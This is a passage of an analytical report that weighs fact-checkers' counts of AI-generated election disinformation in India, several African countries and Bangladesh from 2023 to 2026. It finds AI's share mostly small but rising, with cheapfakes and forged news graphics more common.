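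BOOM's report for the whole of 2024 shows that AI was less common in the election claims it checked than in the other claims it checked. By the end of the year, BOOM had published 307 fact-checks on the general election, and still only 12 (3.9 per cent) involved AI. Of its other 984 checks that year, 96 (nearly 10 per cent) involved AI. Many of these were adverts for fake investments and fake diabetes cures that used cloned celebrity voices, which suggests that fraudsters used AI more than political campaigners did.

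The Deepfakes Analysis Unit ran a tipline for audio and video that people suspected was AI-made. An Indian industry body, the Misinformation Combat Alliance, set it up in March 2024, and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, helped to launch it. ThePrint's *There were fewer deepfakes during the Lok Sabha elections* reports that the unit reviewed "hundreds" of files. Its head, Pamposh Raina, told Context that most of the manipulation in what people flagged used simple methods, although some items contained an element of AI. In an interview with the World Economic Forum (2024), the unit reported more videos with synthetic audio tracks than deepfakes.

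That is useful evidence even without a percentage, because a tipline that asks for deepfakes should receive a much higher proportion of AI content than WhatsApp groups contain. If ordinary editing still predominated, AI fakes were probably either scarce or too convincing to arouse suspicion. Reports from other organisations fit scarcity better. Mayank Vatsa, whose department at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur built a detection tool, had expected to process 50,000 to 100,000 deepfakes during the election but received only 800 to 1,000, according to Jacob. Vatsa thought that making good fakes in Hindi and other local languages still took more money and expertise than most people had. Logically Facts (2024) found that cheapfakes, edited videos and old footage were the most common tools in its own 224 fact-checks.

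| Source | Items counted | Period | AI-made | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garimella and Chauchard | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | August to October 2023 | Fewer than 24 | About 1% |
| Garimella | Over 2,000 viral WhatsApp items | August to October 2023 | Fewer than 12 | Under 0.6% |
| Gupta and Mathews | Project Shakti's stories, number not given | 2024 general election | Not given | 2% |
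| Jacob | 258 BOOM fact-checks on the election | March to May 2024 | 12 | 4.7% |
| BOOM | 1,291 BOOM fact-checks on all subjects | All of 2024 | 108 | 8.4% |

DGAP reports that researchers read 1,536 news articles from January to June 2024 and found 62 AI-related cases in India. Dividing 62 by 1,536 gives 4 per cent, but that does not measure how much content was made with AI, because the total is of news articles. The 62 cases also include uses of AI that deceived nobody.

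### AI that campaigns used openly

Indian parties reportedly planned to spend around $50 million on AI-generated content for the 2024 election, and much of what they commissioned was ordinary campaigning. Gupta and Mathews describe automated phone calls with personalised messages, and a tool that translated Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speeches into languages he does not speak. In Rajasthan, BJP volunteers received WhatsApp videos in which a party leader seemed to greet each of them by name. Software had cloned his voice and matched his lip movements to the words.

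Parties in Tamil Nadu used AI to recreate two dead rivals, the former chief ministers Jayalalithaa and M. Karunanidhi, in videos that supported current candidates. The endorsements were invented, but voters knew that both politicians were dead. Pratik Sinha of the fact-checking website Alt News told Context that people recognise such videos as propaganda, and that a mislabelled or selectively cut clip is more likely to convince them. Satire was also common. Congress put Modi's face on a singer in a music video that called him a thief, and Modi joked about a separate AI clip in which he danced.

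Other clips were meant to pass as real. In two videos, the film stars Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh appeared to criticise Modi and endorse Congress. Neither had said any such thing, and both filed legal complaints. An AI-generated clip that circulated before voting had finished showed Rahul Gandhi being sworn in as prime minister.

A WhatsApp study that looks for any AI content will count an openly AI-generated video of a dead leader if it goes viral, but fact-checkers will usually ignore the video unless somebody shares it with a false claim. Neither count includes phone calls made with cloned voices, because the calls leave nothing in a WhatsApp group and no post to check. Parties could therefore have used AI very heavily even if its share in these counts was only 1 or 5 per cent.

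### Bihar in 2025 and five elections in 2026

BOOM's archive offers the best comparison with later elections, and the share of its election fact-checks that involved AI has risen. *BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026) counts 77 fact-checks on the 2025 Bihar state election, nine of them about deepfakes of political leaders. That is about 12 per cent, compared with less than 5 per cent in the 2024 general election. The Bihar figure may be too low, because the 2024 count also included fakes of celebrities, while the nine may leave out items such as an AI-edited video of the actor Manoj Bajpayee endorsing a party. But nine is a small number, and if the 77 checks were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 6 to 21 per cent. That range slightly overlaps with the one for 2024. The report gives no AI count for the 32 checks on the Delhi election earlier in 2025.

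The increase is much clearer across all subjects. BOOM's AI-related checks rose from 108 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, or from 8.4 to 20.5 per cent of its output. Most of these checks had little to do with elections. Of the 219, 78 covered what Chowdhury classes as "AI slop", mass-produced content that people post to attract clicks, such as a 120-foot snake at a Hindu festival. Another 45 covered a deepfake campaign against prominent Indians, much of which followed India's military action against Pakistan in May 2025.

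BOOM's figures are weak evidence that AI falsehoods replaced older kinds in its checks rather than adding to them. BOOM published 347 checks on national and state elections in 2024 and 109 in 2025, which was a quieter electoral year. Its checks on other subjects barely changed, from 944 to 958, but the number of those involving AI roughly doubled, rising by about a hundred, while the number not involving AI fell by about a hundred. This could be because people making fakes switched to AI, or because BOOM has a fixed number of staff who can check only about 950 such items a year and now choose more AI content.

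The spring 2026 elections in West Bengal, Assam, Tamil Nadu, Kerala and the territory of Puducherry have produced many examples but no figure for the share made with AI. In *Assembly Polls 2026*, written for BOOM, Rizwan (2026) says misinformation became more sophisticated as people deployed AI content "at scale", but does not say how many of BOOM's fact-checks involved AI. One of her examples from West Bengal is an AI-generated image, made to look like CCTV footage, that placed a former BJP member of parliament in a rival party's office. In others, people misrepresented existing videos, passing off one from Bangladesh as Indian security forces beating voters and an old clip of a Holi festival as BJP supporters celebrating.

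Her main example from Tamil Nadu is a forged cover of the magazine Frontline that predicted a wave of support for the film star Vijay. It resembles the fake newspaper covers from Kenya in 2022. The examples from Kerala are AI-generated images that purported to show Modi staging campaign photographs with a large camera crew. One still had the visible watermark of Gemini, Google's AI model.

The largest count comes from Assam, where the Netherlands-based Foundation Diaspora in Action for Human Rights and Democracy found at least 432 AI-generated posts on Facebook and Instagram between November 2025 and early April 2026, according to BOOM (2026). The posts had more than 45 million views in total, 88 per cent of them on posts from one Instagram account. The foundation also described a network of 273 accounts whose content later moved into WhatsApp groups. The network included pages linked to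 the state's BJP chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma. The Quint reports that the Assam branch of Congress also used AI, posting visuals that attacked Sarma's government.

Many of the posts in Assam were inflammatory, but not all of them were meant to pass as real. The BJP shared and later deleted a video in which an AI-generated Sarma shot at images of two Muslim men under the caption "No Mercy". Sarma defended the video as symbolic. The most clearly deceptive posts were 31 confirmed deepfakes that portrayed Gaurav Gogoi, the state's Congress leader, as a Pakistani agent, according to Scroll's *Ahead of Assam polls, AI-generated disinformation targeted Muslims, state Congress chief*. They made up about 7 per cent of the 432 posts. In one, Gogoi appeared to recite Pakistan's national anthem on India's Republic Day.

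The foundation is a campaigning organisation that set out to find AI content, so its examples are better evidence than its conclusion that Assam is a "laboratory" for the rest of India. Its total is a minimum, but it averages fewer than three posts a day across the state. Without a count of the other political posts from the same accounts, nobody can tell whether AI content made up most of their output or a small part of it.

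## What do fact-checkers' records show in Nigeria, Kenya and other African countries?

The Indian counts all date from after ChatGPT's release, but an African study allows a comparison of what fact-checkers found before and after it. Finlay, Makena and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the fault lines*, searched the archive of Africa Check, a fact-checking organisation with staff in several African countries, and sorted its reports on four elections in the same way. Kenya voted before the release, and Nigeria, Senegal and South Africa voted after it.

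### One archive, four elections

Finlay and colleagues collected what they call fake content, meaning false claims that unknown people made up to circulate on social media. They left out Africa Check's reviews of manifestos and politicians' public statements. They searched periods of different lengths to get a reasonable number of items from each country.

| Election | Period searched | Items | Forged branding | Misused photo or video | Listed as AI |
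|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, August 2022 | 42 days | 36 | 25 | 4 | None |
| Nigeria, February and March 2023 | 56 days | 49 | 5 | 12 | None |
| Senegal, March 2024 | 29 days | 11 | 3 | 1 | None |
| South Africa, May 2024 | 72 days | 21 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The study's counts are safer to use than its percentages, which are based on inconsistent totals. For example, four Senegalese items make up 44 per cent in one place and 36 per cent in another.

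In Kenya, 21 of the 36 items falsely used a news outlet's branding. One was an invented opinion poll attributed to the Nation newspaper. Another was a fake Time magazine cover that called Raila Odinga "The Man Who Will Never Be President". Only two items were doctored videos, and one of those just added false subtitles to a speech by William Ruto.

Finlay and colleagues suggest that forgers borrowed news brands because Kenyans trust them. The Kenyan students in their focus groups trusted the media more than students from the other three countries did, and were surprised to learn that the branded examples were fake. The evidence is thin because there were only nine Kenyan students. Still, such trust would explain why forged news branding was so common in Kenya and absent from the Nigerian items, although the same software was available in both countries.

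In Nigeria, 23 items used no particular device to make the claim convincing. Their makers had not fabricated any evidence, even with Photoshop, so image generators and voice cloning would have added little. A chatbot could have written some of the text, but Finlay and colleagues' categories would not show this. Another 12 items misused a real photo or video. One showed a bloodied Labour Party candidate, supposedly after an attack by thugs. The candidate was also an actor, and the picture came from the set of a television series.

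The two AI items from South Africa were videos of American politicians. In one, Joe Biden appeared to threaten sanctions if the governing African National Congress (ANC) won. In the other, Donald Trump appeared to tell South Africans to vote for the MK Party, a new party led by the former president Jacob Zuma. Finlay and colleagues describe both as easy to recognise as fakes. They list both as AI, but in its headline Africa Check called only the Biden video AI-generated and described the Trump video as "doctored", so only one of the two may have been made with AI.

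A more dangerous South African item was a voice recording in isiZulu. In it, a man posing as an ANC provincial official said he wanted to poison the "rotten old Zulu women" who had voted for the MK Party. Finlay and colleagues list it separately from the AI items, and Africa Check described it as a person impersonating the official. A good mimic could have made it with a phone before generative AI existed.

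Two AI items out of 21 in South Africa is a higher share than the 12 out of 258 that BOOM found in India that spring, but 21 items are too few for a precise comparison. The difference between South Africa and Kenya could also be due to chance. If the two AI videos were randomly distributed among the 57 Kenyan and South African items, both would be South African about 13 per cent of the time. AI use very probably rose between the two elections, because few people had access to such tools in August 2022, but Africa Check's archive is too small to demonstrate the increase.

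The archive doesn't show a growing volume of disinformation either. Africa Check published about six of these items a week around the Kenyan election and again around the Nigerian one, then fewer than three a week in Senegal and about two in South Africa. That pace depends on each office's staff as well as on how much disinformation there was to check. Finlay and colleagues warn that the samples differ in quality for this reason. They think the Senegalese sample is likely to be only illustrative, while Africa Check's staff in South Africa felt they had captured "most" of what circulated there. That seems optimistic, since the South African sample has 21 items from ten weeks in a country of 60 million people, many of whom use private messaging.

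Finlay and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that AI's potential to disrupt elections did not seem to have fully materialised. *Testing the fault lines* (2025), a short web page about their study by its publisher, the Heinrich Böll Foundation, gives a different impression. It lists deepfake videos first among the ways people make disinformation, ahead of impersonated media outlets. The study's tables list 21 cases of forged news branding in Kenya alone, but two AI videos across all four countries combined.

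### Nigeria in 2023: 127 checks and talk of a flood

The record for Nigeria is larger. Twelve organisations, including Africa Check and the West African fact-checking organisation Dubawa, formed the Nigerian Fact-checkers' Coalition and worked from two situation rooms in Lagos and Abuja. Dubawa's *Typological analysis of fact-checking by the Nigeria Fact-checkers’ Coalition* covers the 127 claims that the coalition checked and published, 83 around the presidential election on 25 February and 44 around the state elections on 18 March.

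The fact-checkers rated about 72 of the 127 claims incorrect and 29 correct, which leaves about 26 with verdicts in between, such as misleading or unproven. Dubawa's *Five key insights from our election fact-checks* nevertheless cites all 127 as evidence of an "abundance" of misinformation and disinformation.

The analysis sorts the claims by format into 69 videos, 41 images and 17 texts combined with other media. It has no category for AI or audio, so a cloned voice over a still picture would probably count as a video. The coalition found 89 of the 127 claims on Twitter and only eight on WhatsApp, although Dubawa says elsewhere that 95 per cent of Nigerians who are online use WhatsApp. Twitter was easier to monitor, as it had been in Kenya.

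Neither Nigerian record therefore includes a count of AI items. Dubawa's analysts classified items by format and platform, so the lack of an AI category is weak evidence of how common AI was. Its absence from Finlay and colleagues' Nigerian table is more informative, because the same researchers added a row for AI when they needed one for South Africa. They would presumably have done the same for Nigeria if Africa Check had identified many AI fakes there.

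Later accounts, by contrast, describe widespread AI-generated content in Nigeria's 2023 election. allAfrica's *Nigeria's Upcoming Election Marred by Rising AI Disinformation* (2026), a Deutsche Welle report, says deepfakes linking candidates to terrorism "filled" social media before the vote. Dubawa's *AI-generated disinformation looms ahead of Nigeria’s 2027 elections*, which covers events up to July 2025, describes an "inundation" of AI-generated content. Neither report includes a figure for how much of this content there was.

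Some deepfakes clearly circulated. Dubawa's examples include videos in which Hollywood actors, Elon Musk and Donald Trump appeared to endorse Peter Obi, the Labour Party's candidate. Fact-checkers may also have ignored many that looked too silly to need checking. But a few examples don't amount to an inundation, and neither Nigerian record supports that description.

Part of the difference may come from people using "deepfake" loosely. Prime Business Africa's *How Deepfake Audio-visuals Were Used To Shape Political Narratives* (2023) opens with a photo that seemed to show Obi in an office with a senior Nigerian official and a British law enforcement officer. The photo was a cheapfake that somebody made by cutting the three people out of different pictures and pasting them together, which people could have done decades earlier.

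Voice recordings are harder to classify. Shortly before the presidential vote, a recording spread in which the opposition candidate Atiku Abubakar and two allies seemed to discuss rigging the election. Abubakar's aide said opponents had made it with AI. Prime Business Africa wrote that the Centre for Democracy and Development (CDD), a research organisation in the coalition, ran it through the detection tool Deepware and reported that it was "97% fake". But the CDD also described the recording as real clips of the men's voices edited together, which would make it a cheapfake too.

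Silas Jonathan, a fact-checker at Dubawa, told Finlay and colleagues that he spent many hours on the same recording with specialist software and could not establish whether it was real. But Dubawa later reported that experts had "confirmed" that somebody pieced it together from old speeches, which doesn't require AI. The same article lists the mismatched voices and unnatural pauses as signs of a synthetic deepfake.

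Another recording appeared to feature former president Olusegun Obasanjo, after the electoral commission refused to suspend the collation of results. Olagunju (2023) reports in the news site TheCable that fact-checkers compared the voice with eight authentic speeches. None of the comparisons reached the 80 per cent threshold for a match, and TheCable judged the clip doctored. The test is reasonable evidence that the speaker was not Obasanjo, but it does not show whether the voice was a poor AI clone or a human mimic, since both would fail.

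Finlay and colleagues' table for Nigeria has no row for voice recordings, although their interviews suggested that fake recordings may have been more widespread there than their sample showed. The best archive of the 2023 election is therefore largely missing the fakes most likely to have been made with AI. Even if someone added these recordings, it would be unclear how many to count as AI-generated.

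### The "religious war" recording

The same difficulty arose after the election with an alleged recording of Peter Obi, the only Christian among the four leading candidates. He had come third and wanted to overturn the result in court. At the start of April 2023, the online newspaper Peoples Gazette published what it said was a leaked phone call from the eve of the election. A voice like Obi's asks Bishop David Oyedepo, the founder of a large Pentecostal church, to speak to Christians in the south-west and in Kwara state, and says, "This is a religious war." Nigerians came to call the recording the "Yes Daddy" audio because the speaker addresses the bishop as "Daddy".

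By noon on 2 April the newspaper's Twitter post had more than 6.9 million views, according to PRNigeria (2023), a news outlet that also checks facts. The post had 6,211 likes, almost as many as the 6,251 likes and comments that Dubawa counted on Twitter for all the claims the coalition had checked around the state elections.

Obi called the recording fake. He denied ever saying, thinking or implying that the election was a religious war, and said his lawyers would take action against Peoples Gazette. His party called the recording a "deep fake audio file" that the governing All Progressives Congress (APC) was using to damage him. The newspaper stood by the recording. It suspended the reporter who wrote the story, but said this was because of his conduct on social media.

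Obi's team did not agree on a defence. According to News Central's *Nigeria’s Labour Party in Disarray Over Alleged Leaked Phone Conversation*, one spokesman said that Obi's opponents were taking the audio out of context, while another said that someone had manipulated it. The first reply suggests that the call took place, though the spokesman may have answered before he knew the facts. Leadership, a Nigerian newspaper, reported that Festus Keyamo, spokesman for the rival APC campaign, announced that he had confirmed the recording's authenticity and said that Obi would never be president.

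At least three groups published an analysis within days.

| Who analysed it | How | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation for Investigative Journalism (FIJ) | Deepware | Neither AI-generated nor edited |
| PRNigeria | "Digital and forensic" checks, and a check of where Obi was | No evidence of AI; largely factual |
| Democracy Watchman, a Twitter account | Adobe Premiere Pro and an open-source AI detector | Four clips joined together; AI-generated |

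None of these is strong evidence. A column in Peoples Gazette cites FIJ's result to argue that Obi could not win a libel case, a conclusion in which the newspaper had an interest. A Daily Trust columnist, in *Daddying onto the frontline*, also accepted the result and described the audio as completely authentic. FIJ used Deepware, the same tool with which the CDD had judged the Abubakar recording 97 per cent fake. Neither result means much unless we know how often Deepware is wrong about compressed phone audio and Nigerian voices. A clean result also cannot rule out a human impersonator.

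Newsdiaryonline's *PRNigeria Fact-Checks Obi, Oyedepo Phone Conversation over 2023 Election* reports that PRNigeria checked Obi's movements and found that he had tweeted on 23 February about arriving in the city of Onitsha, which matched the account of the call. This check is useful but limited, because a forger could have read the same tweet.

Democracy Watchman's analysis has the most obvious problems. The analyst looked for joins in a sound recording using "Scene Edit Detection", a function of the video-editing program Premiere Pro. Even if the recording consisted of four clips, somebody might have shortened a genuine call before leaking it. The claim that AI generated the voices therefore depends on the open-source detector, which the analyst trusted because they considered AI "99% reliable" for this purpose.

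Obi never sued. In September 2025 Tanko Yunusa, who had issued the party's "deep fake" statement, said that Obi had only threatened legal action and had not planned to take it, and that avoiding years in court "does not equate to guilt" (Peoples Gazette, 2025). A libel case might have forced the newspaper to explain where the recording came from and let experts examine the original file, which would be far more informative than scans of a copy from Twitter.

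It is therefore still unclear whether the call was genuine, edited or synthetic, though the public analyses weakly suggest it was genuine. If it was, it belongs with the cases in which politicians dismiss real evidence as AI. Tallies of the 2023 election should not count it as an AI fake, and articles that list it as one rely on one side's claim.

### Later elections, from Ghana to Uganda

Much of the writing on more recent African elections consists of warnings or individual cases. Dubawa's 2025 article mentions "notable use" of deepfakes, bot networks and manipulated media in Ghana's 2024 election, but gives no figures. In June 2026, before Zambia's election, police warned people not to create or share misleading AI-generated content that showed violence and other offensive material (Whitehead, 2026, *Zambia Police Warn Against AI-Generated Misinformation Targeting Officials Ahead of 2026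 Elections*). The warning shows that the authorities were concerned, though police also have their own reasons to discourage posts that embarrass officials. It does not measure how much of this content Zambians saw.

*The Evolving Role of Deepfakes in Shaping Gendered Disinformation* (Nyamwire and Iyer, 2026) is the most detailed recent source. Pollicy, an African civic technology organisation, published this study of women in politics in July 2026. It draws on published reports and on monitoring by a partner organisation in each of four countries: Tanzania, Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire, which held elections in October 2025, and Uganda, which held one in January 2026. The study describes cases but gives no totals for AI items or for all the disinformation the partners saw.

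The best-established AI case comes from Uganda. In a TikTok clip that spread in May 2025, the speaker of parliament seemed to attack the president for apologising to the Buganda kingdom while ignoring atrocities elsewhere. The speaker said the voice was not hers, and a university student pleaded guilty to creating and sharing the clip. It appeared days before the speaker collected nomination forms for a senior post in the governing party.

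It is less certain that AI was used in a second Ugandan case. A video seemed to show an aspiring youth member of parliament in a compromising situation. Nyamwire and Iyer describe it as AI-generated, with her face placed on another person's body, but they don't describe any technical test. Her supporters also said it was AI-generated, while critics suggested that she had leaked the video herself to attract attention. In a third case, manipulated pictures and videos presented a senior politician as bedridden, and commenters speculated that she had HIV. It is also unclear how much of this manipulation required AI.

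In Tanzania, a video appeared to show President Samia Suluhu Hassan praising the Kenyan journalist Larry Madowo after he had reported on killings during protests, and offering him her daughter in marriage. Africa Check found that the footage came from her September 2021 speech to the United Nations and that the audio was AI-generated. Two other videos that Nyamwire and Iyer discuss were a common kind of cheapfake, in which footage from other countries was presented as unrest in Tanzania. One came from Kenya's 2024 tax protests and the other from Nepal.

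Most of the cases from Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire involve no AI. People in Cameroon accused women candidates, without evidence, of embezzlement and of affairs with senior officials, and attacked them for being single or for how they dressed. One woman left the race to escape the abuse. In Côte d'Ivoire, a former first lady's picture circulated with statements she had never made, and a young activist faced a backlash for agreeing to work with the governing party. Nyamwire and Iyer cite a report that AI-generated images appeared in campaign posters and short videos in Cameroon, but they don't connect these to the attacks on women.

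By this count, the study describes about eleven cases in the four countries. AI may have played a part in four, and the evidence for it is good in two, the Ugandan speaker's voice and the Tanzanian president's. The partners chose which cases to report, so these numbers can't be used to estimate AI's share of disinformation about women. But most of the study's examples are rumours, insults and misused footage, which undercuts its conclusion that people attack women in politics "particularly through deepfakes".

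The study also reports fewer deepfakes of men than of women. Its partners were monitoring disinformation about women, so they would have found fewer deepfakes of men even if both were equally common. Nyamwire and Iyer acknowledge that the lack of systematic data limits the comparison.

A better argument for taking sexual deepfakes seriously is that AI may have added something new here, even if such videos are a small part of the total. Most of the AI fakes in these records have an obvious, simpler substitute, such as a forged letter in place of a cloned voice. Before face-swapping software, a convincing sexual video of a particular candidate was much harder to produce, and the usual substitute was a rumour. Archives of fact-checked election claims are a poor place to look for these videos, because fact-checkers may reasonably decide not to publicise an intimate video further.

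### Nigeria in January 2027 and Kenya in August

Nigeria will elect its president on 16 January 2027 and its state governors on 6 February, according to the *Full Election Calendar* of the Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC). At the end of October 2026, INEC ruled out a postponement (Kalu, 2026, *2027*). President Bola Tinubu, Atiku Abubakar and Peter Obi, the top three candidates in 2023, are all running again, along with 15 others (Adeleye, 2026, *Nigeria*).

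Lois Ugbede, an assistant editor at Dubawa, told Deutsche Welle in November 2026 that "AI-driven disinformation is serious and is becoming commonplace." She based this on Dubawa's monitoring, so it deserves more weight than a general warning. But she gave no figure, and people might reasonably call AI commonplace whether it made up a twentieth or half of false claims.

She gave the example of parties already using inflated crowds to suggest a large following. Kenyan campaigns did this in 2022 with old photographs of other rallies. If Nigerian parties are now generating the crowds, AI has made the pictures harder to trace, because fact-checkers have no original to find with a reverse image search. AI may not have increased the number of fake crowds.

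Dubawa's 2025 article gives examples of this content. On 10 July 2025, the day Obi denied ever meeting the late military ruler Sani Abacha, an X account posted an AI-generated picture of the two men drinking tea together. Eight days later, the post and a follow-up video had about 134,000 views. A TikTok video in which Donald Trump seemed to talk about Nigeria's oil and politics had 421,500 views. A more dangerous example was a fake news broadcast claiming that soldiers were guarding cattle in Yelwata, a town where gunmen had killed more than 100 people days earlier.

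Other items on Dubawa's list are slapstick, such as a fistfight between Tinubu and Obasanjo, and few viewers would take them for real events. Counting them, like counting the openly artificial videos in India, is a poor way to measure deception. Dubawa chose its examples to illustrate a threat and doesn't report how many other political falsehoods it checked in the same months.

INEC's preliminary voter register reportedly contains photos that look AI-generated, as well as duplicate names and dead people. INEC's chairman, Joash Amupitan, said it was investigating and announced a unit to monitor AI threats and detect deepfakes. Fake photos on a register would be a problem of fraud or poor record-keeping, so they shouldn't be counted as disinformation that voters see.

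The January vote is a good opportunity for comparison with 2023 because the main targets of disinformation are the same. Coders would need to add categories for AI and voice recordings to those used by Finlay and colleagues, and apply both to the old items as well as the new ones. They would also need a rule for disputed recordings like Obi's.

Kenya is due to vote in August 2027, and its 2022 election provides a cleaner baseline. Africa Check's archive has 36 items from the six weeks around the 2022 vote, none of them AI-made. Kenya's paid influencers have since adopted AI images. If the archive again has 36 items for the same period in 2027, at least six would have to be AI-made for the increase to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The threshold would also be six for Nigeria, with 49 items at each election, if none of its 2023 items was AI-made. In Kenya it would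 be just as important to count the forged newspaper graphics again, to see whether AI items had merely replaced them.

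## Did AI's share grow between Bangladesh's elections of 2024 and 2026?

Bangladesh has already had the kind of repeat vote that Nigeria and Kenya will have in 2027, with national elections on 7 January 2024 and 12 February 2026. Four fact-checking organisations covered both. AI's share of the falsehoods that fact-checkers examined rose from about 2 per cent in the first election to about 12 per cent in the second. They also examined more falsehoods overall in 2026, but most of the increase did not involve AI.

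Any difference in disinformation between the two elections could be due to politics as well as to AI. In 2024 the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) boycotted the vote, and Sheikh Hasina's Awami League was certain to win. A student-led uprising ended Hasina's rule that August, and an interim government under Muhammad Yunus later barred her party from the 2026 election. The BNP won that election comfortably against an alliance led by Jamaat-e-Islami, an Islamist party that had returned to open politics after the uprising. It was the first genuinely competitive election since 2008, according to the EU Election Observation Mission's *Bangladesh 2026 Final Report* (2026).

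### The "20 to 1" figure for January 2024

Cheapfakes were over 20 times more prevalent than deepfakes in Bangladesh, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. The figure probably comes from Diya (2024), who wrote in *Political cheap fakes are a blind spot for platforms* that nearly half of the false content in the 2024 election involved cheapfakes and less than 2 per cent involved deepfakes. Those percentages match those in a study by Rahman and Dip (2024), which the fact-checking organisation FactWatch published a month after the vote.

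Rahman and Dip collected 200 reports that FactWatch, AFP, BOOM Bangladesh and Rumor Scanner had published between 15 November 2023 and election day. After they removed duplicates, 157 items remained. Three of these (1.9 per cent) were deepfake videos. In a separate breakdown by technique, altered videos and images made up 43.9 per cent. The "over 20 times" figure presumably comes from dividing 43.9 by 1.9, which gives 23.

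But the two percentages have different bases. The shares of the six non-AI techniques already add up to about 100 per cent, so Rahman and Dip seem to have left deepfakes out of that total. Altered images are also only one kind of cheapfake. The study lists other kinds separately, including misleading video thumbnails, old footage and fake quotes. If everything except the three deepfakes counts as a cheapfake, the ratio is 154 to 3, or about 51 to 1. But finding just two more deepfakes among the 157 items would have cut it to about 30 to 1.

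Three may be an undercount, because some of the fake recordings of politicians' phone calls that Rahman and Dip mention could have been voice clones. Fact-checkers ignored these recordings because they did not go viral. But other accounts also suggest that AI was rare. BOOM (2024) called political deepfakes in Bangladesh "sparse". Global Voices' *Bangladesh* (2024) mentions reports of a "concerning amount of synthetic media" around the election, but that phrase includes cheapfakes.

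### What nine organisations found in 2026

Dismislab, a Bangladeshi fact-checking and media research organisation, combined the work of nine organisations for the 2026 election, including the four from the 2024 study. Raso (2026), in *2026 election misinformation trends*, reports that the nine debunked 1,185 distinct political falsehoods between 11 December and 20 February, of which 150, or nearly 13 per cent, involved AI. Of the 528 falsehoods directly about the election, about 12 per cent, or around 63, were made or altered with AI.

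A FactWatch researcher found that 16 per cent of the 94 election-period cases in the organisation's own archive were AI-generated, according to the Dhaka Tribune's *How disinformation engineered Bangladesh’s electoral narrative* (2026). That is only about 15 cases, so the difference between 12 and 16 per cent means little.

| | 2024 election | 2026 election | 2026, all political falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
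| Period | 54 days, ending on election day | 72 days, ending eight days after the vote | The same 72 days |
| Fact-checking organisations | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Distinct items | 157 | 528 | 1,185 |
| Items per day | 2.9 | 7.3 | 16.5 |
| AI-made or altered | 3 (1.9%) | About 63 (12%) | 150 (12.7%) |
| AI items per day | 0.06 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

The 2024 items include a few about the school curriculum and the banks, so their scope falls between those of the two 2026 counts. The definition of AI also differs, since Rahman and Dip counted only deepfake videos, while Dismislab included AI images. Nearly seven in ten of Dismislab's AI items about the election were videos. If only those are counted, AI's share in 2026 was about 8 per cent, which is still roughly four times the 2024 figure and too large an increase to be explained by chance.

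Fact-checkers examined 4.4 more election falsehoods a day in 2026 than in 2024, and AI items made up 0.8 of those, or just under a fifth. On the wider political count, AI's part of the increase was about 15 per cent. Some of these AI items probably replaced cheapfakes that people would otherwise have made.

Forged news graphics grew far more. Bangladeshi news outlets post "photocards" on Facebook that combine a picture, a headline and a logo, and forgers copy the design. Forged cards made up 54.5 per cent of the falsehoods in Dismislab's 2026 analysis, or about four a day on the election count. In 2024, all types of images together made up 14 per cent of the items, or 0.4 a day. The two studies may have sorted formats differently, but forged cards seem to account for well over half of the increase on either count. They are the same kind of fake as the newspaper covers from Kenya's 2022 campaign.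 The EU observers also found that cards styled as breaking news, from accounts posing as news outlets, drew the most engagement online.

AI also did not drive the surge in falsehoods just before the vote. Fact-checkers found 95 election falsehoods in the last 48 hours, when Bangladesh bans campaigning, compared with 11 or 12 a day during the campaign. Only 11 AI-made political falsehoods appeared in those two days, about 10 per cent of the political total and a share slightly below the average for the whole period. Much of the rest was old footage of events such as security drills and attacks on polling stations, passed off as current.

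AI fakes and cheapfakes often made the same false claims. *How disinformation played during the Bangladesh national election* (Aman, 2024) lists false claims that candidates had withdrawn among the common rumours of January 2024. One was a deepfake in which Abdullah Nahid Nigar, an independent, appeared to withdraw on the morning of the vote, according to Prothom Alo's *Deepfake and cheapfake fears in elections, 10 tactics used more* (2026). In 2026, AI-generated videos falsely announced that two more independents had withdrawn, and an ordinary Facebook post made the same claim about a BNP candidate.

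There was a similar overlap in threats against Hindus. A forged news card quoted Jamaat's leader as saying that Hindus must vote for his party or be sent to India. IANS's *AI‑generated deception widely used to shape Bangladesh election outcomes* (2026) describes AI-generated minority characters who delivered much the same message. Its account comes from a study by the non-profit Activate Rights, which also found explicit AI images of women candidates. As in Uganda, these images have no equally easy substitute made without AI.

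### How much of the 2025 increase could AI explain?

Dismislab's review of 2025 covers all subjects, not just politics. Fact-checked misinformation rose by 30 per cent that year, and 417 items, or one in ten, were AI-made, according to Asia News Network's *Misinformation in Bangladesh rose by 30 percent in 2025* (2026). That implies about 4,170 items in 2025 and 3,200 in 2024, an increase of roughly 960. Even if no items in 2024 were AI-made, AI would account for at most 417 of the extra items, or about 43 per cent, and at least 540 would have been made without it. AI's true share of the increase must be lower, because fact-checkers had already found some AI fakes in 2024.

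Events may explain part of the rise more simply. Political falsehoods averaged around 200 a month in 2025 but reached 408 in December. The main subjects that month were the killing of the activist Sharif Osman Hadi and the illness and death of Khaleda Zia, the former prime minister who led the BNP.

Much of the national trend may also reflect the output of one organisation. Rumor Scanner (2026) counted 4,195 pieces of misinformation in 2025, about as many as Dismislab counted across all the organisations it followed. The two must use different counting rules. Rumor Scanner's *521 cases of Misinformation Identified in December* reports 110 falsehoods about the election. *Fake alliances, seat-sharing, and surveys shape election disinformation narratives* (Raso, 2026) reports that Dismislab found only 89 from all nine organisations between 16 December and 15 January. A change in Rumor Scanner's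 staff or methods could therefore alter the national figures considerably.

### Why the other 2026 figures range from 72 to 86,000

Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh's 2026 election* (2026) reports the smallest figure, from a study of 72 AI fakes that fact-checkers had debunked. The article calls the election "AI-saturated", but the study can't support this because it collected only AI items. The article describes 20 of the 72 as "AI-edited" photocards with false quotes. The total would be 52 without these cards, which anyone could make with an ordinary image editor, and the article doesn't explain how the study identified AI in them.

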